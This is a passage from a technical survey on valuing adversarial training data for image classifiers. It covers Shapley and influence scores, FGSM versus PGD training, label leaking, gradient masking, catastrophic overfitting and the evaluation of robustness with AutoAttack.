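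Adversarial training that regenerates its examples computes them from the current weights instead. The worst $\ell_\infty$ change of size $\epsilon$ lowers the margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and the worst $\ell_2$ change of length $r$ lowers it by $r\|w\|_2$. An input that withstands every $\ell_\infty$ change up to $\epsilon$ therefore also withstands every $\ell_2$ change up to $\epsilon\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ and 784 pixels, this $\ell_2$ limit is 5.6 for Gaussian weights, 2.8 when a quarter of the pixels carry nearly all the weight, and 0.25 when one pixel does. Training against FGSM penalises the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, and such penalties tend to concentrate weight on fewer pixels. FGSM training can therefore reduce the $\ell_2$ protection that comes with each unit of $\ell_\infty$ protection.

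This argument changes what the MNIST experiment can say about attack algorithms. Because FGSM is exact on a two-class linear model, PGD with enough steps under the same limit would produce identical examples with the same value. If Jia and colleagues attacked the logistic regression itself, the advantage from matching probably came from the difference in norm and in the size of the changes, and it may disappear between two algorithms that share a norm limit. (With ten digits, the same geometry applies to each pair of labels, with the difference between their weight vectors in place of $w$.)

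### Influence scores on attacked inputs

Shapley values need many retrained models, so later work on robustness turned to influence functions. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, noted that Shapley studies had mostly valued data for ordinary performance, with little or no work on robustness. They attacked every input in a validation set and estimated how removing each training example would change the loss on the attacked inputs. For a logistic regression with weights $\theta$, the attack is

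$$x' = x - \gamma\,\frac{\theta \cdot x + b}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

This is the shortest $\ell_2$ path to the boundary, stretched by $\gamma$ so that the input lands on the other side. The influence of removing training example $i$ is then

$$I(-x_i) = \sum_{(x',\,y)} \nabla_\theta L(x', y)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i),$$

where the sum runs over the attacked validation inputs. The factor $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i)$ is the influence function's estimate of the change in weights, with $H$ as defined earlier, and the other factor converts that into a change in loss. A negative score means that removing the example should help.

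In a test on synthetic data, Chhabra and colleagues trained a model on 150 points from two Gaussian clusters, then removed the 10 points with the most harmful scores. Accuracy on the attacked validation set rose from 0.01 to 0.42. They also removed 125 of the points one at a time, retraining the model each time, and found a rank correlation of 0.99 between estimated and actual influence.

The attack formula affects how the accuracy of 0.42 can be interpreted. Substituting $x'$ into the model gives a score of $(1-\gamma)(\theta \cdot x + b)$, which always has the opposite sign to the original score. The attack therefore flips every prediction, including the wrong ones, so a model's accuracy on the attacked set is one minus its accuracy on the benign set. The initial accuracy of 0.01 is consistent with a benign accuracy of about 0.99. Applying the formula to the retrained model would also flip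 every prediction, whatever its training data, so an accuracy of 0.42 under a fresh attack would mean a benign accuracy of only 0.58. The improvement more plausibly reflects resistance to stored examples that lie just across the old boundary, many of which the model can classify correctly after a small shift in the boundary.

Chhabra and colleagues removed up to 5% of the training data from four real datasets, which covered income records, bank marketing, faces and toxic comments. Accuracy on attacked test inputs improved on all four, while removing random examples did not help as much. They also tested an attacker who altered a random 5 to 25% of the test inputs, and found that removing 2.5% of the training data raised accuracy above its level before the attack. They call this attacker adaptive because it can choose which inputs to alter. However, they trimmed the data and retrained the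 model after the attack, so they did not test an attacker who knew the new weights.

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, kept the same attack but simplified the score by dropping $H^{-1}$, leaving the inner product of the gradients from the training example and the attacked validation set. Besides removing harmful examples, they tried flipping their labels and giving training examples weights that grew with their scores. The table shows percentage accuracy on three of the datasets, averaged over ten attacks that each altered 5 to 25% of the test inputs. LiSSA is an older method that approximates the effect of $H^{-1}$.

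| Dataset | Before attack | After attack | Labels flipped (inner product) | Labels flipped (LiSSA) | Reweighted (inner product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 80.31 | 70.79 | 87.45 | 86.07 | 86.17 |
| CelebA faces | 85.26 | 75.33 | 77.28 | 68.68 | 75.10 |
| Toxic comments | 73.58 | 66.18 | 70.43 | 73.30 | 70.82 |

The losses are about as large as the flipping argument implies. If the attack reverses every prediction on an average of 15% of the inputs, accuracy should fall to 71.2%, 74.7% and 66.5% on the three datasets.

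Much of the improvement in the bank result, which looks the most impressive, has little to do with robustness. Even if the attacker altered a quarter of the inputs and the new model classified all of those correctly, an overall accuracy of 87.45% would require at least 83% on the unaltered inputs, compared with 80.31% before. Flipping the labels must therefore have also improved accuracy on unaltered inputs. On the CelebA faces, the improvement of two points is smaller than the spread between attacks, and flipping labels according to LiSSA made accuracy lower than with no defence. Two reasonable estimates of the same quantity thus led to models that differed in accuracy by almost nine points on one dataset.

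### How an influence score rewards a matched attack

For logistic regression, the inner product has a form simple enough to connect these scores with the MNIST result. Leaving out the bias term, the gradient on an input is $-q\,y\,x$, where $q$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. The score of training example $i$ for an attacked validation input is then

$$q_i\,q'\,(y_i x_i) \cdot (y\,x').$$

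A training example earns credit for resembling attacked inputs that share its label and loses credit for resembling those that don't.

Suppose an attack has already shifted the training input by $-y_i\,a$, and another has shifted the validation input by $-y\,a'$. The vectors $a$ and $a'$ each point along either $w$ or $\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Apart from the weights $q_i q'$, the score becomes

$$(y_i x_i)\cdot(y\,x) \;-\; (y_i x_i)\cdot a' \;-\; (y\,x)\cdot a \;+\; a \cdot a',$$

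where $x_i$ and $x$ now stand for the two images before any alteration. For a benign training example $a$ is zero, and only the first two terms remain. If the test attack moves along $w$ and the model classifies the training image correctly, the second term lowers the score, and it does so more as the attack grows. This matches the fall in benign values that Jia and colleagues observed.

The score of an adversarial training example also includes the last term, which depends on both the training attack and the test attack. If all changes have the same length $r$, this term is $r^2$ when the attacks match. For an FGSM training example and a Carlini-Wagner test example, it is about $0.80\,r^2$, assuming the model's weights are Gaussian. If the weights $q_i q'$ are equal for all four pairings, adding the scores of the two matched pairings and subtracting those of the two unmatched ones cancels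 every other term. This leaves the squared distance between the FGSM change and the Carlini-Wagner change, which is positive whenever the two differ.

The calculation also shows that the size of the change to an example could matter more than whether the training and test attacks match. On the last term alone, an FGSM example gets a higher value than a Carlini-Wagner example, even on a Carlini-Wagner test, if the FGSM change is more than 1.25 times as long as the Carlini-Wagner change. Such a difference is likely unless the experimenter controls for length, because only Carlini-Wagner minimises the change. Rescaling both kinds of change to the same $\ell_2$ length would make the MNIST experiment cleaner.

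This is a first-order account of one training step near a finished model, whereas a Shapley value averages over models trained on every subset of the training data. Jia and colleagues compared the two on iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. Influence scores computed only on the full dataset correlated with the Shapley values but did not reproduce them. Scores that applied influence functions to all the marginal contributions approximated them much more closely.

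### Changes in the test inputs

The noise experiment by Shen and colleagues shows a different way that values respond to altered test inputs, because it uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights to attack. An invented example illustrates the mechanism. A classifier gives a single test image the label of the nearest training image. The training set contains a benign image and an adversarial copy of it, both correctly labelled, and an image of another class. The utility is 1 if the classifier labels the test image correctly and 0 otherwise.

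When the test image is benign, the benign training image is nearest, followed by its adversarial copy and then the image of the other class. Either of the first two is enough for a correct answer, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 and the third has a value of zero. If an attack then moves the test image so that the adversarial copy is nearest, the image of the other class second and the benign image last, the values become 5/6 for the adversarial copy, 1/3 for the benign image and −1/6 for the image of the other class. The change in the order of the neighbours is enough to produce the same reversal that Jia and colleagues found with a linear model.

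Random noise also reorders neighbours, though in no particular direction. Shen and colleagues gave two reasons why values shrank towards zero. For a test input near the boundary between classes, noise made positive and negative contributions cancel, which narrowed the range of values. For an input far from the boundary, the prediction usually stayed the same, but credit became less concentrated and fewer training examples kept a positive value. With two such inputs in the test set, noise reduced the number of training examples with positive values by about 700, compared with about 500 and 300 in the other combinations tested.

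An attack would probably not produce the same mixture of effects. Carlini-Wagner with $\kappa = 0$ moves every successful test input to a boundary, so cancellation near boundaries could dominate. A large FGSM change can push an input well into another class's region. Its neighbours there consistently have the wrong label, so their values should turn negative rather than shrink. Shen and colleagues tested neither attack.

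They also propose a correction for noisy test inputs. It rescales the values, separately for inputs near and far from a boundary, so that their spread matches that on a clean test, and then shifts them to restore the original share of positive values. On one synthetic and six real datasets, this brought the noisy values much closer to the clean ones. The correction makes sense for data prices that should not depend on measurement noise. But on an attacked test set, it would remove part of the change in value that the valuation was meant to measure.

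### Randomness in training

Noise from random training affects the values of some examples more than others. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, note that measurements of small contributions are often less reliable than those of large ones. Adversarial training with PGD adds more randomness because each attack starts from a random point. Logistic regression is much less affected because its loss has no separate local minima where different runs could end.

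Wang and Jia (2023) proposed *Data Banzhaf* as a valuation method that is more robust to such noise. It uses the Banzhaf value, another formula from cooperative game theory, which gives every subset the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \big[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. Only one subset contains all the other examples, so the comparison made by adding the example to that subset receives a weight of $1/N$, and any random error in it directly affects the value.

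Suppose a developer has 20 examples, trains one model on every subset, and each model's score contains an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The resulting error has a standard deviation of about $0.09\sigma$ in a Shapley value and $0.002\sigma$ in a Banzhaf value. The average Shapley value is a twentieth of the total utility, so if $\sigma$ is a tenth of the total, the error is nearly a fifth of the average value, enough to reorder examples of similar worth. Developers can't train on every subset of a larger dataset, so their estimates of both values also have sampling error.

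Like Shapley values, Banzhaf values add across utilities, so they also change linearly with the share of attacked inputs. But they do not generally sum to the total utility. In the earlier case with one benign example and two near-identical adversarial ones, the Banzhaf values are 0.575, 0.125 and 0.125, which sum to 0.825, while the total utility is 0.8. This mismatch makes it awkward to divide a fixed payment using Banzhaf values, but it matters little for ranking examples.

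### Contributors who manipulate their scores

Contributors also have a reason to alter their data if their pay depends on the scores. Wang and colleagues studied a developer who buys data repeatedly and, for each validation input, pays a fixed sum for each of the $k$ training examples with the highest attribution scores. In their setup, a dishonest contributor can make only small changes to real examples and cannot see the other contributors' data or the validation set.

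One method, the Shadow Attack, assumes that the contributor knows the general distribution of the data and the training procedure. The contributor trains substitute models on similar data, then iteratively adjusts its own examples to increase the inner product between their gradients and those of a substitute validation set. The other, the Outlier Attack, needs only the predictions of the developer's previous model. Many attribution methods tend to give unusual examples high scores, so the contributor creates adversarial examples by searching for small changes that raise the model's loss.

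In image classification and text generation, the Shadow Attack raised the contributor's payment to between 200% and 456% of its original level, and the Outlier Attack raised it to between 185% and 643%. (These are the figures as the introduction gives them. The abstract describes the Shadow Attack's 200% as the size of the increase.)

The Outlier Attack makes adversarial training data harder to value. In the logistic formula above, an example's score is proportional to $q_i$, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. If an attack raises this probability from 0.05 to 0.95, the example's gradient grows 19-fold, ignoring the small change in the input. An adversarial example can therefore have a high influence score mainly because the current model gets it wrong, and the sign of the score depends on which validation inputs it resembles. A buyer who wants robustness could check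 the scores by retraining without the expensive examples and running new attacks on the retrained model.

### Deep networks

None of these experiments values training examples for an adversarially trained deep network. Chhabra and colleagues extended their removal experiments to a network with two hidden layers and reported similar trends, but they did not train it adversarially. For non-linear models, they generally compute influence using a linear model fitted to the network's internal representation of each input, in place of the network itself. Yang and colleagues warn that influence functions are not accurate valuation tools for deep models. They recommend the inner product mainly for telling helpful examples from harmful ones, and only once the model has trained sufficiently.

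Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, examined how sensitive such scores are to small changes in the training data. They applied TRAK, an attribution method that treats a trained network as approximately linear around its final weights, to a ResNet-18 image network trained on CIFAR-10. For pairs of training examples, they tried to prove that no small change in the training distribution could reverse the order of the two scores. When they measured change by Euclidean distance, they could not prove this for any pair.

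The cause was division by very small numbers. TRAK scores involve the inverse of a matrix that records how much the network's features vary in each direction. In some directions the features barely vary, so a small change there can have a very large effect on the bound. When Li and colleagues measured change relative to the natural variation in each direction, they could certify 68.7% of the pairs. The zero may reflect the bound more than the scores, because failing to prove that a ranking is stable does not show that it is unstable. The higher figure depends on a distance that counts movement in low-variation directions as large, so the guarantee covers less of that movement. Neither result involves attacked test inputs.

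Shapley values would avoid these approximations but require far more computation. The group-testing method of Jia and colleagues would need on the order of 48,000 trained models for 1000 examples, and each model takes several times more computation to train adversarially. Even for ordinary logistic regression on the bank data, with 18,292 training examples, Chhabra and colleagues took 11.2 hours to estimate Shapley values by sampling and less than two seconds to compute influence scores.

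Comparing kinds of data rather than single examples takes much less computation. With three players, a benign set, an FGSM set and a Carlini-Wagner set, exact Shapley values need seven trained models, or 70 if the experimenter repeats each run with ten random seeds. The players could also be permissions to run a given attack during training, which would give regenerated examples a value without requiring a fixed list of them. The experimenter would run new attacks on each trained model, using both algorithms under the same norm limit, so that the values measured the effect of the algorithm separately from that of the perturbation type.

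## Training on one attack algorithm and testing on another

The MNIST valuation changed both the attack algorithm and the perturbation type. Other experiments kept the $\ell_\infty$ limit fixed and changed only the algorithm. They compare whole training procedures, so they measure the value of a kind of data rather than of a single example, but most of them use deep networks. Training on PGD examples improved accuracy against the other algorithms tested under the same limit. Training on plain FGSM examples could produce excellent accuracy against FGSM but zero accuracy against PGD.

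### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained the large image network Inception v3 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1000 classes. Half of each batch consisted of adversarial images made against the network's current weights. They drew the limit $\epsilon$ at random for each image, up to 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, because networks trained with a fixed $\epsilon$ became robust only at that value.

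The network trained on FGSM classified 76.6% of benign images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images. The FGSM images therefore cannot be the true worst case, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst allowed change is never higher than benign accuracy.

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. They define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. FGSM uses the true label $y$ in a single gradient step, which produces a simple, predictable pattern that a network can learn to recognise and use to recover the label.

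The two-class linear model from the previous section shows how easy this can be. Suppose an attacker makes stored FGSM examples against fixed weights $v$, and let $s = \mathrm{sign}(v)$. If no weight is zero and the attack does not clip the pixels, then

$$x' \cdot s = x \cdot s - y\,\epsilon\,d.$$

On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the last term has magnitude 196. The pixels of an average digit sum to only about 100, so $x \cdot s$ cannot outweigh it, and the sign of $x' \cdot s$ reveals the label regardless of the digit. Benign digits have no perturbation, so the rule has no basis for predicting their labels. The rule is also unreliable on Carlini-Wagner examples, because a change of length 1.5 along $v$ shifts $x' \cdot s$ by only about 34 if the weights are Gaussian.

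A linear model can apply this rule if it trains mostly on stored FGSM examples, and a Shapley calculation includes many subsets made up mostly of such examples. If Jia and colleagues made their training and test examples against the same fixed weights, part of the advantage they found for attack-matched data could come from models using this rule to infer labels.

A comparison by Kurakin and colleagues suggests how much the true label contributed on ImageNet. They trained a network on a version of FGSM that uses the network's predicted label instead of the true one. For any image the network classifies correctly, this version makes the same change as ordinary FGSM. Yet training on it raised accuracy under ordinary FGSM by only about 3 points over a network without adversarial training, compared with 39 to 47 points for training on ordinary FGSM.

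Networks can also score well without label reading. Training on a single step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, which doesn't use the true label, gave 72.2% to 76.2% accuracy under FGSM. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports accuracy above the benign level under an attack that had no access to true labels. Its measurements suggest that, for some values of $\epsilon$, moving in the one-step direction lowered the loss.

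### Gradient masking

The network trained on least-likely-label steps was 73.9% accurate against that attack at $\epsilon = 16$. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step in small increments under the same limit, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network trained only on benign images. Against an iterative version of FGSM, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the one trained only on benign images (23.2% versus 25.9%).

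Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why this can happen. Training on a one-step attack lowers the loss only at the point the attack picks. Two different solutions can do this with the same training loss. One is real robustness, where the loss is low everywhere inside the limit. The other is gradient masking, where the loss surface bends close to each image, so that the gradient there leads the attack to a harmless point.

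In an invented example, an attacker can move an image along a line by any amount from −1 to 1. The loss is 0.1 at the original image (position 0). To the right, it rises slightly, then falls back to 0.1 at +1. To the left, it dips, then climbs to 3 at −1. FGSM follows the slope at the original image and jumps to +1, where the loss is only 0.1, so training on that point has little to correct. PGD from a random start at −0.5 climbs to −1, where the loss is 3.

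Tramèr and colleagues compared one-step and iterative attacks on ImageNet networks. The one-step least-likely-label attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on a standard Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger on the adversarially trained network, so the loss surface had not simply become flat.

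They then added a small random step before the gradient step, keeping the total change within the same limit. This raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than following the gradient at the image. Attacks made against other networks, without any knowledge of this one, caused errors of 35% to 36%, also more than the one-step gradient attack made against the network itself.

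Mądry and colleagues directly compared training on FGSM with training on PGD, using CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8 on the same 0 to 255 scale. The table gives percentage accuracy for their larger network.

| Training images | Benign test | FGSM test | PGD test, 7 steps | PGD test, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

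The FGSM-trained network was also more accurate under FGSM than on benign images, so the attack had probably leaked some labels. But the network was only 53.7% accurate on FGSM images generated against a separately trained benign network. Adding a random first step had exposed this weakness on ImageNet, but here accuracy after it was still 95.0%.

Training data can be overvalued when it matches the test attack. On the FGSM test, replacing benign training images with FGSM images adds 62.4 points, while replacing them with PGD images adds 23.4. On the 20-step PGD test, the FGSM images subtract 3.5 points and the PGD images add 42.3. A valuation that tested only with FGSM would rank FGSM data far above PGD data because the network had adapted to the patterns FGSM produces, even though it has no resistance to a stronger attack under the same perturbation limit.

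PGD data also have a large advantage on the PGD test, but the same explanation doesn't apply, because they improve accuracy against FGSM too.

### Why PGD training carries over to other algorithms

Let $\delta_a$ be the change made by any attack that stays inside the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. Its loss cannot exceed the maximum, so

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_a, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;=\; L(\theta, x+\delta_{\mathrm{PGD}}, y) + g,$$

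where $g$ is the amount by which PGD falls short of the maximum. If the right-hand side is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy, the network gives the correct label a probability above one half under every allowed attack.

The same inequality holds with FGSM in place of PGD. Training on either attack directly lowers only the first term, so $g$ can grow, as it does with FGSM in the invented example. PGD takes many small steps from a random start, which makes it much harder for training to produce a network with high loss nearby that the attack misses. The inequality still doesn't guarantee that $g$ stays small, so the argument depends on evidence that other attacks do no better than PGD.

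On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network scored 46.8% against 30-step PGD using the Carlini-Wagner loss, a point more than against ordinary 20-step PGD. They did not publish a Carlini-Wagner figure for the FGSM-trained network, whose accuracy PGD had already reduced to zero. On MNIST, changing the loss function did not lower the PGD-trained network's accuracy, which was 93.2% under 40-step PGD and 94.0% under the Carlini-Wagner loss, but a longer search of 100 steps with 20 restarts lowered it to 89.3%.

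Robustness under an $\ell_\infty$ limit is unusually easy to achieve on MNIST. Over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly black or white, so rounding each pixel removes most of an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues rounded the inputs of an ordinary network and found an error of at most 11.4% under an iterative attack, close to the PGD-trained network's 10.7% under the strongest attack against it.

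For robustness to carry over from one attack to another, the network also needs enough capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD examples, the networks predicted the same class for every input. Kurakin and colleagues had trained on iterative examples on ImageNet without benefit, and suspected that training this way required much larger models.

A more varied set of attacks can still find errors that PGD misses. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that its defence has 44.83% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 39.43% under AutoAttack. This drop of about five points is small compared with the collapse of FGSM-trained networks, but large enough to change the ranking of defences that differ by a point or two.

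### Sudden failure in single-step training

Seven-step PGD requires seven gradient computations per training update, so researchers kept looking for a way to make one step work. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that a small change to FGSM was enough. They started each perturbation at a random point within the limit, took one step of size $\alpha$, and clipped the result. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with $\epsilon = 8/255$, tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

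| Training attack | Step size | Benign accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, start at the image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 82.46 | 50.69 |

Wong and colleagues describe the randomised version as just as effective as PGD training. That is true when it is compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training, but PGD training with the same speed improvements scored 4.6 points higher than the best FGSM version and took 69 minutes instead of 12.

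When training failed, accuracy under PGD dropped to zero within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that the training perturbations lacked variety. FGSM that starts from the original image changes every pixel by $-\epsilon$, 0 or $+\epsilon$, so the network never trains on changes of intermediate size. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD against the failed networks, it tended to find pixel changes well below the limit of $\epsilon$.

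The step sizes fit this account. From a uniform random start, a step of $\epsilon$ leaves about half the pixels at the limit and spreads the rest between their original values and the limit. A step of $2\epsilon$ pushes every pixel to the limit wherever it started, which removes the variety the random start added. But more variety is not always better, since a step of $1.25\epsilon$, which leaves about 62% of the pixels at the limit, worked better than a step of $\epsilon$.

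*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the training images, and reports that it also occurs with a one-step attack other than FGSM. In its CIFAR-10 run, accuracy under PGD fell suddenly around epoch 13, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both the training and the test images. A developer who monitored only accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, would have seen an improvement just as the network lost its robustness, even when using fresh test images.

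Wong and colleagues detected the failure by running 5-step PGD on a single training batch. With plain FGSM, stopping in time preserved 38.86% robust accuracy, but benign accuracy was only 71.14%. They also checked that successful one-step training was not another case of masking. For small MNIST networks, they used an exact solver to compute the share of test digits that no $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.1 could turn into errors. That share was 96.8% after randomised FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

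Such failures would add a lot of noise to a valuation that depends on retraining. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues ran the random-step method of Tramèr and colleagues with ten random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so even the ten-run average has a standard error of about 11 points. Wong and colleagues' own version averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, which gives a standard error of about 0.24 points.

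Later work proposed many remedies for this collapse, including learned starting points, perturbations carried over from earlier epochs, and penalties that keep the gradients at benign and adversarial inputs similar. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists these and argues that none adequately explains the mechanism behind the collapse. *SORA* (2026), which proposes another training attack that needs little compute, still uses plain FGSM training as a baseline when measuring how well newer methods avoid the collapse.

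### Stored and regenerated examples

Regenerating examples at every step makes gradient masking possible, because the same weights determine both the network's predictions and the quality of the attack. Stored examples made against another network remove this connection, because the new network's weights have no effect on how those examples were generated.

Tramèr and colleagues built ensemble adversarial training on this idea. In each batch, they replaced half the images with one-step adversarial examples made from either the current network or one of several fixed, previously trained networks, chosen at random. They tested the resulting network on adversarial examples that five attack algorithms had made using networks not involved in training. The table gives the percentage error for Inception ResNet v2, another large image network. The last column shows the worst error over all the transferred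 attacks.

| Training | Benign images | Own one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign images only | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| With regenerated examples | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| With regenerated examples and examples from fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Adding adversarial examples made with fixed networks left the trained network less robust to one-step attacks computed on itself, but more robust to attacks computed on other networks. Valuing the added examples on the matched test would therefore have given them a negative value. The network also finished first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defences.

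A network trained with attacks from other, fixed networks was still vulnerable to attackers who knew its weights. Its error under white-box iterative attacks was about the same as after ordinary one-step adversarial training, which had given almost no protection. Using a greater variety of source networks also helped little. For Inception v3, going from two fixed source networks to three reduced the highest error on transferred attacks only from 34.0% to 33.4%, while the error on one-step attacks computed from the model itself rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from generating attacks independently of the network being trained.

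They also proved that, with high probability, the expected loss on a new attack exceeds the average loss on the stored training attacks by at most a measure of how different the attacks are, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. The difference is small if the new attack separates robust models from weak ones in much the same way as the old attacks did. The bound doesn't require the new attack to respect any norm limit. But nobody can measure the difference for an attack that doesn't exist yet, so the theorem gives a condition under which stored examples keep their value but can't be used to predict whether future attacks will meet it.

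Simple pipelines still commonly use stored adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), for instance, combines FGSM images with the original data in a single training set. For such data, the definition of "attack-matched" has to include the network that the attack targeted, as well as the algorithm and the perturbation limit. A Shapley value computed from stored examples and stored test inputs mainly measures an example's contribution to robustness against transferred attacks. It may be a poor guide to that example's contribution when an attacker can run a new search against the finished model.

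### From single attacks to adaptive evaluation

Masking affects many defences besides one-step training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven of them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the three causes of masking they identified. Some defences include operations with no usable gradient. Some add randomness, so the gradient varies from one run to the next. Others chain so many computations that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows extremely large. In each case, gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist.

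Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of masking, which *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* applies to its own defence:

- A one-step attack should not succeed more often than an iterative one. Accuracy was 76.81% after one step and 44.83% after 40.
- Attacks transferred from another network should not beat white-box attacks. Accuracy under transferred PGD was 70.13%.
- An attack without an effective limit should always succeed, and accuracy did fall to zero.
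- Random search should not find adversarial examples where gradients fail. A search of 100,000 random points around each image that had withstood PGD found none.
- A larger limit should make the attack more successful. Accuracy fell from 44.83% to 8.12% as the limit grew from 8/255 to 64/255.

The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network fails the second check, because transferred FGSM examples reduced its accuracy far more than FGSM examples computed on the network itself. An evaluator could therefore find the problem without knowing about PGD. Passing all five checks is less conclusive than failing one. Carlini and colleagues call their 2019 checklist of evaluation flaws "neither necessary nor sufficient", and expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item.

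A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented 13 more published defences. The developers of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, but only incomplete ones. No single strategy would have been enough for all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, an automated set of four attacks that serves as a useful minimum test of robustness. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes. One maximises the usual training loss, and the other maximises a rescaled margin between logits, similar to the Carlini-Wagner loss. The third, FAB, searches for a small change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square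 Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so it is less affected by gradient masking. All settings are fixed in advance, so a developer cannot weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

The resulting score is the union accuracy under all four attacks. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on particular classifiers, but at least one always worked well. Using AutoAttack as the utility in a data valuation would therefore give less credit for adapting to one algorithm. The valuation would still need an adaptive attack, since training data could help a model against these four attacks but not against a fifth.

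By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defence models and showed the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy for each, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and runs it on 1024 validation images with several $\ell_\infty$ limits.

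Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many assessments of attacks still use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. In cross-attack training experiments, a faulty or underpowered implementation of Carlini-Wagner could make FGSM training data appear to protect against that attack.

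## Training on one type of perturbation and testing on another

Adversarial training under an $\ell_\infty$ limit gives no guarantee against an attack that works outside the limit, for instance by bending the image. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, measured how much protection carries over anyway. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet and tested them against 32 attacks of five types:

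- limits on the pixel change in the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms, at six, six and seven strengths
- a JPEG attack at six strengths, which limits the change in each of the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression computes from the pixels
- an elastic attack at seven strengths, which shifts pixels along a smooth field of small movements

Each network trained only on adversarial images of one type, regenerated at every step. All the attacks except $\ell_1$ used PGD, so the experiment mostly varied the perturbation type rather than the attack algorithm.

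### Why one strength is not enough

The limits for different perturbation types have no common unit. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 is measured in brightness levels, while an elastic limit of 8 concerns distances between pixels. In a follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) estimated the difficulty of each attack by training directly against it. At the largest limit they chose for each type, this training reached 64.7% accuracy against simulated fog, 12.9% against $\ell_\infty$ and 1.1% against JPEG. By that standard, a network that scored 40% against the same fog attack and 10% against the same JPEG attack would be doing badly on fog and very well on JPEG.

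Testing at a single attack strength can also make robustness seem to transfer when it doesn't. One $\ell_2$-trained network appeared to resist elastic attacks at small sizes but failed at large ones. The earlier paper also shows the opposite error, using deliberately lopsided ranges that made the $\ell_1$ and elastic attacks look stronger than they were. Its recommended range starts where training against the attack barely reduces accuracy and ends where the attack defeats most training or confuses people. Even within such ranges, Kang and colleagues drew only conclusions that didn't depend on how difficulty grows with the perturbation limit.

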